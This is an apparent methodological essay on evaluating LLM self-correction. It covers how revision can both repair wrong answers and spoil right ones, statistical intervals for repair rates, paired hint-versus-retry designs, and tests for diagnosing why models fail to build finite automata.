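Accuracy after a revision depends on the right answers a model keeps as well as the wrong ones it repairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split it into these two parts. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired, the later accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-k) + (1-a)c.$$

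They call $1-k$ the confidence level and $c$ the critique score. Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the formula for the change in accuracy that the previous section applied to Lee's experiment. Two of their results on GSM8K, from models that are now old, show how the parts combine:

| | Llama3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| Right answers kept | 91.7% | 96.8% |
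| Wrong answers repaired | 44.9% | 23.9% |
| Points lost | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Points gained | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Later accuracy | 78.1% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers than Llama did, but its accuracy still fell because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

A standard hint test revises only wrong answers, so $k$ is always zero and accuracy cannot fall. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how this affects real results, using the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues. With oracle labels, which protected its right answers, GPT-4 gained four right answers, which must have come from four repairs. Without the labels, it fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. The published totals are consistent with GPT-4 spoiling eight right answers and repairing none, or spoiling 17 and repairing all nine of its errors.

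Reitich also ran an experiment that resembles a hint test. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in the prompt. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%), but it also changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. If Reitich had tested only the wrong answers, Mistral's solutions would have looked helpful.

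A tester who looks only at the repair rate can also choose the wrong prompt. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of asking Llama3-8B-Instruct to reconsider its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they asked the question again, the model repaired 29.8% of its wrong answers and kept 86.0% of its right ones. A prompt that told it to look for errors raised the repair rate to 62.3% but cut the share of right answers kept to 54.6%. Initial accuracy was 62.3%, so the formula gives a final accuracy of 64.8% after the plain repeat and 57.5% after the critical prompt.

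Newer models still change some correct answers to wrong ones when they review their work. In *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation matter, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and spoiled 10 on a second look, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15. Counting only corrections would make Terra look about half as good as Sol, but Terra's net gain was 2 choices and Sol's was 21.

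Yang and colleagues also propose a single score that is meant to remove the influence of initial accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no change:

$$\text{RSS} = \frac{a' - a^2}{2a - 2a^2}$$

Llama scores 0.67 on GSM8K and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.37. The score is a poor fit for hint tests. A model reaches its upper limit of 1 by keeping every right answer and repairing wrong ones at a rate equal to its initial accuracy, and a good hint can easily push the repair rate higher than that. When only wrong answers are revised, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + c/(2a)$, where $c$ is the repair rate and $a$ is the initial accuracy, so a low starting accuracy inflates the score. GPT-5.1 started at 20.67% on the unseen automata problems and repaired at least 46% of its failures in every difficulty class, which would give it a score above 1.6.

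### When repeated revision lowers accuracy

If a model revises every answer several times, and $c$ and $k$ stay the same in each round, accuracy moves steadily towards a fixed level:

$$a_t = a^* - (1-k-c)^t\,(a^* - a_0), \qquad a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and report that it closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds. $a^*$ is the same break-even point as for a single revision, so a model that starts above it gets worse with each round. At GPT-4 Turbo's rates on GSM8K, $a^*$ is 0.239/(0.239 + 0.032), or 88.2%, so more rounds would bring the model's accuracy further down from 93.6%.

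If $k$ is zero, the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. In practice, accuracy in hint tests stays below that, partly because the tests stop after a few stages and partly because $c$ falls as the easier problems drop out.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, an updated version of *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), treat the model as both the controller and the system under control. Their rule is to revise only when

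$$\frac{c}{k} > \frac{a}{1-a},$$

which is the same break-even condition written another way. It becomes very demanding at high accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time has to repair wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it abandons right ones, and at 95% it needs more than 19 times.

Liu and Meng tested seven models, all since superseded, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of questions that need several reasoning steps. Four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Of the other three, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. Each of these three abandoned fewer than 0.5% of its right answers. When Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 2% to zero, and it gained 0.2 points instead of losing 6.2.

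The intervention is good evidence that abandoning right answers caused the loss. The 0.5% boundary does not apply to every model, however. Under the paper's rule, a model with 50% accuracy could abandon 5% of its right answers and still improve if it repaired more than 5% of its wrong ones.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, shows how starting accuracy affects the results of self-correction within a single test. When five models without built-in reasoning tried to correct themselves, they changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and 233 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

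### How uncertain a repair rate is

GPT-5.1 repaired 30.76% of its difficult automata failures after the first hint. This percentage and the others in the column fit any total that is a multiple of 13, such as 39 or 52. A total of 13 would mean 4 repairs after the first hint, 2 at the second stage and 7 problems never solved, while a total of 65 would mean 20, 10 and 35. GPT-5.1 solved only about 37 of the 180 unseen problems, so it must have failed at least 37 of the 74 difficult ones. The total could therefore be 13 only if Shelat and colleagues gave hints on a sample of the failures.

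A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. The method that produces it should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a repair rate $\hat p$ on $n$ problems, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| GPT-5.1, difficult problems | Repaired | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
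| First hint, if 13 failures | 4 of 13 | 12.7% to 57.6% |
| First hint, if 65 failures | 20 of 65 | 20.9% to 42.8% |
| Final hint, if 13 failures | 0 of 7 | 0% to 35.4% |
| Final hint, if 65 failures | 0 of 35 | 0% to 9.9% |

The 65 failures make it almost certain that the final hint did little for GPT-5.1 on difficult problems. With 13 failures, the hint could have had a true repair rate of one in three and still have repaired none of the seven by chance.

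The failure counts also matter for interpreting the puzzling rise in GPT-5.1's first-hint share, from 10% on medium problems to 31% on difficult ones. Chance could plausibly explain the rise if there were about 60 medium failures and 13 difficult ones, but not if there were 65 difficult ones. The 10% figure is also one of those that cannot be a simple share of the benchmark's problems.

Many papers use a simpler interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which relies on the central limit theorem and is unreliable in small samples. With zero repairs in seven attempts, it runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true repair rate could be higher. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets and found that even with 100 questions, the simpler method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend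 the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

A tester needs about 96 problems to estimate a repair rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way, and about 384 to estimate it to within five. These totals count only problems that reach the stage being measured. Only a third of Grok's medium failures reached the final hint, so getting 96 problems at that stage would take about 290 initial failures.

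### Paired comparisons and repeated attempts

A tester can estimate a hint effect more precisely by giving the model both a hint and a no-hint retry on every failed answer, in separate sessions. Suppose the results for 100 failures are:

| | Repaired on retry | Not repaired on retry |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with hint | 25 | 20 |
| Not repaired with hint | 5 | 50 |

The hint effect is 45% − 30% = 15 points. It depends only on the 25 problems where the two conditions gave different results, of which the model solved 20 with the hint and 5 without it. Under McNemar's test, if the hint were useless, each of these problems would be equally likely to favor either condition, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

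The paired results give a rough 95% interval of 6 to 24 points for the effect. If the same rates had come from two separate groups of 100 failures, the interval would be 2 to 28 points, because differences in difficulty between the groups would add noise.

Reitich measured harm with a paired comparison. Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, once with only the task and the program in the prompt, and once with material from Mistral added. It broke 28 programs without the added material and 100 with it, an increase of 20.2 percentage points (interval 15.4 to 24.9). Of the programs that broke in only one condition, 83 broke with the material and 11 without it.

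Making several attempts per problem reduces the effect of chance on each problem's result, but it doesn't add new problems. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 failed problems, and repairs half of them every time and the other half never. Treating the 200 attempts as independent gives an interval of 43% to 57% for the repair rate. But all ten attempts at each problem had the same outcome, so there are only 20 independent results, and the interval is 30% to 70%. The simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each problem first, then calculate the uncertainty across problems. Bowyer and colleagues warn that clustered standard errors, the usual correction for grouped results, are also unreliable with little data.

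### Timeouts and malformed answers

A model that times out on its first attempt may only need another try. Suppose 100 initial failures consist of 20 timeouts and 80 wrong machines, and the first hint stage repairs 16 of the timeouts and 24 of the wrong machines. The repair rate is 40% overall and 30% for the wrong machines, but only the 30% is relevant to error correction. The same applies to answers that the checker cannot read. Testers should retry both kinds of failure without a hint and start the hint stages only when there is a readable wrong answer.

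The tester should decide in advance how to score timeouts during the hint stages. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the time limit is part of the test. But a longer prompt may cause more timeouts, which would make a detailed hint look worse than a short one. If 40 of 100 problems are repaired, 50 are still wrong and 10 time out, the repair rate is 40% with timeouts counted as failures and 44% with them left out. It would have been 50% if all 10 had finished correctly. If a conclusion changes between 40% and 50%, the tester should rerun the problems that timed out with a longer limit.

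### What to publish

Kamoi and colleagues provide a general checklist for experiments on self-correction. For a graded hint test, readers also need:

- the number of problems in each difficulty class, and how many each model failed at first
- the number that entered each hint stage, with separate counts of repairs, wrong answers, timeouts and malformed answers
- the outcome of every attempt at every problem, including the no-hint retries, so that others can make paired comparisons
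- the results of giving the same hints on right answers
- the full text of each hint, with the faulty answer it was written for
- the number of attempts per problem, the model settings, and the method behind each interval

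## What the stage of repair says about the cause of failure

A score can show that a model repaired an error after a certain hint, but Shelat and colleagues also wanted to know why the model made the error. A wrong answer often has more than one possible explanation. For example, the problem about the fourth-to-last letter also required that `bb` never come before an `a`. The three models' wrong machines share a mistake: each moves to a state from which it never accepts if a string starts with `bb`, but may still accept if `bb` comes later, as Grok's does with `abba`.

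The models may have misread the condition as "does not start with `bb`". Or they may have interpreted it correctly but then failed to apply it to strings that start with `a`. The counterexample `abba` could lead to a repair in either case, so a repair would not show which explanation was right.

### Repair after counterexamples

Shelat and colleagues take repair at the first stage as a sign that the model misinterpreted the task. One error they describe fits this well. A model overlooked the $(a+b)$ in $a^*(a+b)(a+b)^*a$ and read the expression as "ends with `a`". The expression matches every string of two or more letters that ends in `a`, so the two readings differ only on the string `a`. If the model were told that its machine wrongly accepts `a`, it would have good reason to reread the expression and would probably find the $(a+b)$ it had missed.

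But the model could also add an exception for `a` and keep its misreading. Such an exception is usually a local patch, but here it produces a correct machine, so even an exact check could not show whether the model had changed its reading. The paper also uses this expression to illustrate a different cause, a failure to preserve constraints when an expression joins parts together. A model could handle the four parts separately but not the whole. The two descriptions may refer to different outputs, but they show how easily one problem can illustrate either cause.

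Counterexamples can also help a model that read the task correctly. If the loop in F2 was a slip in filling in the table, tracing `abab` would expose it. The model might also have succeeded on a retry without any strings, as in the null model. Or it might have learned enough of the language from the strings to build the machine while still misreading the notation.

Sometimes a model fails because the problem is unclear. In one story problem, a juice company has five syrups, each assigned a digit, and a sweet juice consists of mango (2) and grape (4). The machine must accept the strings that make up a flavour, but the problem does not say whether the order of the syrups matters. If a model's machine accepts `24` and rejects `42`, the counterexample `42` shows that order does not matter. The model would then repair its machine because the hint supplied a missing instruction.

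### Repair after an error-location hint

Repair at the second stage is meant to indicate incomplete reasoning. Suppose a model fails to repair F2 after seeing `abab`, but succeeds after learning that one of the transitions out of P is wrong. It had the expression and a string to trace both times, so the only new information was where to look. This is consistent with a model that understood L but never worked out what should happen at P after an `a`.

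One more attempt could produce the same result, especially if the hint gives the model a reason to doubt its answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) took failed maths solutions by two older models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut each solution at one of four points, and let the model continue with or without a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrases contained no information about the error, but with them the models recovered about 15% of the failed solutions. When the cut came 90% of the way through, continuing without a phrase almost never worked. The published location prompt for L gives little more information than these phrases, so it may have worked in a similar way.

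The content of a hint can also contradict the cause inferred from the stage of repair. If a location hint in the automata study named interpretation as the faulty step and the model then repaired its machine, the stage would suggest incomplete reasoning, although the tester had already identified a misreading. Anyone who writes such a hint has to diagnose the error first. Recording that diagnosis and having a second person check it would be more direct than inferring a cause from the stage.

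### Failure after explicit disclosure

Failure after a full disclosure most strongly suggests inconsistency when the model makes the requested change but damages the rest of the table. With F2, for example, the model might redirect P to A in all ten attempts but break another transition each time, despite having plenty of room to reason.

The published test provides much weaker evidence. The final prompt for L was vague, and a model may also fail to use clear feedback, the "resistance" that Jiang and colleagues observed. The output limit could also cause failures. GPT-5.1's wrong machine for the fourth-to-last-letter problem had 33 states. A table of that size takes roughly 1,000 tokens, well within the limit of 4,000, but a model whose hidden reasoning counts towards the limit could run out before finishing it.

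The published script records why each reply ended and how many tokens it used. Anyone with the logs from the hint calls could count how many of the final failures had hit the token limit.

### The diagnoses applied to the published results

If we take the intended diagnoses literally, the failures of GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1 divide like this, in percent:

| Diagnosis | GPT-5.1, medium | GPT-5.1, difficult | Grok-4.1, medium | Grok-4.1, difficult |
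|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading (repaired after first hint) | 10.13 | 30.76 | 39.20 | 52.93 |
| Incomplete reasoning (after second hint) | 16.10 | 15.38 | 27.67 | 7.83 |
| No diagnosis (after final hint) | 36.17 | 0 | 13.33 | 0 |
| Inconsistency (never repaired) | 37.60 | 53.86 | 19.80 | 39.24 |

Both models show more shallow misreadings on harder problems, although a simple link between difficulty and depth of error, like the one in the error depth hypothesis, predicts fewer. They also show more inconsistency on these problems, so harder problems seem to produce more errors of both kinds, shallow and deep.

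This could be because the difficult class mixes two types of problem. According to the appendix, it includes the story problems, which are ambiguous or easy to misread, and a few example strings could resolve many of those failures. It also includes long expressions that need large machines, where a few strings would help less. Separate results for each type would test this explanation. The pattern could also be due to chance.

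For Grok, the reversal disappears if we combine the first two stages. By the end of the second stage, it had repaired 66.9% of its medium failures and 60.8% of its difficult ones. GPT-5.1 had still repaired a larger share of its difficult failures (46.1%) than of its medium ones (26.2%). More than a third of GPT-5.1's medium failures have no diagnosis, because the model repaired them only after the final hint.

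### How much one repair should change the diagnosis

Suppose that half of a model's failures are misreadings (M) and half are inconsistent machines (I). After counterexamples, the model repairs 70% of the misreadings and 30% of the inconsistent machines. Out of 100 failures, it repairs 35 misreadings and 15 inconsistent machines. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a repaired failure (R) was a misreading:

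$$P(M \mid R) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.70$$

The repair has raised the probability of a misreading from 50% to only 70%, so this diagnosis would be wrong three times in ten. Less favourable assumptions weaken it further:

| Change to the example | Probability of a misreading after a repair |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| A retry alone already repairs 40% of both kinds, and the hint works as above on the rest | 59% |
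| Incomplete reasoning is a third, equally likely cause, with a 50% repair rate | 47% |
| Only 20% of failures are misreadings | 37% |

The share of failures repaired at the first stage is also not the same as the share of misreadings. If Grok repaired 70% of the misreadings among its medium failures and 30% of the rest, its overall repair rate of 39.2% would mean that only 23% of those failures were misreadings, since $0.7m + 0.3(1-m) = 0.392$ gives $m = 0.23$. These rates cannot apply to GPT-5.1, which repaired only 10.13% of its medium failures, less than either rate. To find the real rates, a tester needs failures whose cause is known from some other test.

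### Testing each cause directly

A tester can check for a misreading by having the model classify strings before it builds the automaton. Petty et al. (2026) use this kind of task in RELIC, where a model must decide whether a given grammar generates a particular string. For L, the test could mix the 11 strings of up to six letters that F2 wrongly accepts with strings that belong to L. If the model places those 11 strings in L, it has probably misread `bb`. If it classifies them correctly and then builds F2, it read the rule correctly and made the error during construction. The model should classify the strings in a separate session, because thinking about `abab` could itself prevent the error.

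A few wrong labels are not enough to show a misreading, because they could also be slips. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen et al., 2026) treats language models as fallible classifiers and presents a learning algorithm that tolerates their mistakes. A misreading should produce errors on one type of string, whereas slips should be scattered across the list.

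Suppose that models that misread fail this test 90% of the time and other models fail it 10% of the time. If a model fails the test and then repairs its machine after a counterexample, the probability of a misreading in the example above rises from 70% to about 95%. This assumes that the two results are independent among models with the same cause of failure.

The tester can separate the choice of states from the choice of transitions by supplying the meanings of the five states and asking for the ten transitions. *RFCLLM* (2026) has a similar task for network protocols, in which the model predicts the next state from the current state and a condition. The tester should ask for each transition separately, then for the whole table. A model that gets all ten right separately but makes errors in the table has trouble with consistency. A model that failed the original problem but succeeds at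 both of these tasks probably misread the expression or could not find the right states.

The model can also simulate its own automaton. On `abab`, F2 passes through the states S, A, P, P, Y. If the model reports S, A, P, A, P, it is following the machine it meant to build, and the loop was probably a slip in writing the table. If it traces F2 correctly and reports that accepting `abab` is right, it has misread L.

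A wrong trace could also mean that the model is bad at following tables. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with machines whose states and actions were unrelated words, such as "cat" and "red". Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the models in the automata study, followed a machine with 40 states and two actions perfectly for 50 steps. With two states and 40 actions, it was in the right state only about half the time after 50 steps. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. The machines for L have only two letters, so following the table one letter at a time should not have been Gemini's main difficulty.

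But the models performed much worse when they had to process two actions in one reply, unless they could reason in writing. This is another reason not to limit replies to the finished table.

Samiei and colleagues score each step in two ways. Turn accuracy counts a step as correct if it follows from the model's previous state, even if that state was wrong. Task accuracy also requires the model to be in the true state. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete six steps without an error about 94% of the time, but 50 steps only about 61% of the time. To find which part of a step fails, a tester could use the approach in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026), which divides each transition into seven smaller steps and has the model explain each one.

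The tester can plant a single wrong transition to create an error with a known cause. A model's own wrong machine can have many possible corrections, and *Correcting Deterministic Finite Automata for Didactic Feedback* (2026) represents all of them because students may have had different solutions in mind. For L, the tester could change the correct machine so that A loops on `b`. A model that treats `bb` as any two `b`s might fix this error but also make P loop on `a`. A model that fixes only the planted error can interpret L and keep the table consistent, so its original failure probably came from designing the states.

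Planted errors may be easier to repair than natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On GSM8K problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. When their reasoning went wrong without a planted error, the final answer was right at most 11% of the time. Part of this gap may come from differences in problem difficulty, since the planted errors also appeared in easy problems, while natural errors are more common in hard ones. Planted errors still substantially reduced the accuracy of every model that Silver and colleagues tested except DeepSeek-R1.

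The last test varies the output budget. The tester repeats the failed disclosure stage with the same hint and limits of, say, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. These results would support the different causes:

| Test | Result | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Classify strings | Wrong on the type of string that the machine gets wrong | Misreading |
| Fill in transitions from state meanings | Right one at a time, wrong in the full table | Inconsistency |
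| Simulate its own machine | Follows the intended transition and not the written one | Slip in writing the table |
| Repair a planted error | Also changes good transitions to fit a wrong rule | Misreading |
| Repair a planted error | Fixes it and changes nothing else | Difficulty in designing the states |
| Increase the output budget | Failures largely disappear | Output limit |

### The checker does the noticing

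Even a correct diagnosis is weak evidence about intrinsic self-correction, because the checker has already noticed the error for the model. Suppose a model would notice 20% of its errors by itself and can repair 50% of all its errors once it knows they exist. It would notice and repair 10% of its errors if the two abilities are independent, 20% if it notices only errors it can repair, and none if it notices only errors it cannot repair. A hint test with a suitable control can estimate the repair rate, but not how often the model notices errors by itself.

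A model can replace a wrong answer without noticing that it was wrong. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku repaired far more errors than it had recognised. Failure in a hint test is easier to interpret than success, because a model that cannot repair an error after being given clear and accurate information about it is unlikely to do so unaided under the same conditions.

### Corrections before the answer

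A reasoning model may find and fix an error before it submits its first answer. The checker then marks that answer correct, so the problem never enters the hint stages.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to search eight attempts at each of 600 maths problems for solutions in which the model solving the problem went wrong, changed course and reached the right answer. A correction is reactive if the model responds to a visible sign of error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive if it questions an earlier step when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

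The six models without special reasoning training made between 10 and 44 such corrections each, in under 1% of their 4,800 solutions. The four reasoning models made many more:

| Reasoning model | Corrected solutions | Proactive share | Doubts about work that was really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 22.2% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 731 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
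| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 680 | 30.7% | 23.9% |

Most of the doubts were about correct work, but Kim and colleagues argue that they are still useful because many errors never produce a contradiction for the model to react to. When they trained the 32B model on 800 solutions without expressions of doubt, its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 24 to 13. The training may also have shortened the model's reasoning, which could explain part of the drop. Tsui's results also suggest that rechecking helps. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on error-correction tasks from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% scored by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

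Two other studies found that such corrections contribute little. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extracted every candidate answer from the reasoning of eight models. Over 90% of the passages between consecutive candidates left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. All the reasoning after the first candidate raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) found that small models changed strategy in about 6.3% of more than a million solutions, and that these changes seldom improved accuracy. But prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points.

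Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a complete candidate answer, while Kim and colleagues also included corrections made before one. Both results could be true if reasoning models repair most of their errors before they complete an answer. The models in all these studies are small or old by now, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

A model can look worse in a hint test if it repairs errors before submitting an answer. Suppose two models each make errors in 40 of 100 first drafts, and both can repair the same 24. The first submits all 40 wrong drafts and repairs 24 after seeing counterexamples, a repair rate of 60%. The second repairs 20 of the 24 while reasoning, submits the remaining 20 wrong answers, and repairs four after seeing counterexamples, a rate of 20%. Both finish with 84 correct answers.

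Most commercial models do not expose the reasoning that would reveal early repairs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) counted words that signal a correction, but for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash it could search only summaries of the reasoning. Such counts can miss repairs even in full traces. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, the DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the planted error in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K cases, although they answered far more of them correctly.

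With an open model and an automaton problem, a tester can do better by extracting every complete transition table from the reasoning and running the exact checker on each one. If F2 appears as a draft and the model submits the correct five-state machine, the model has repaired its error without a hint.
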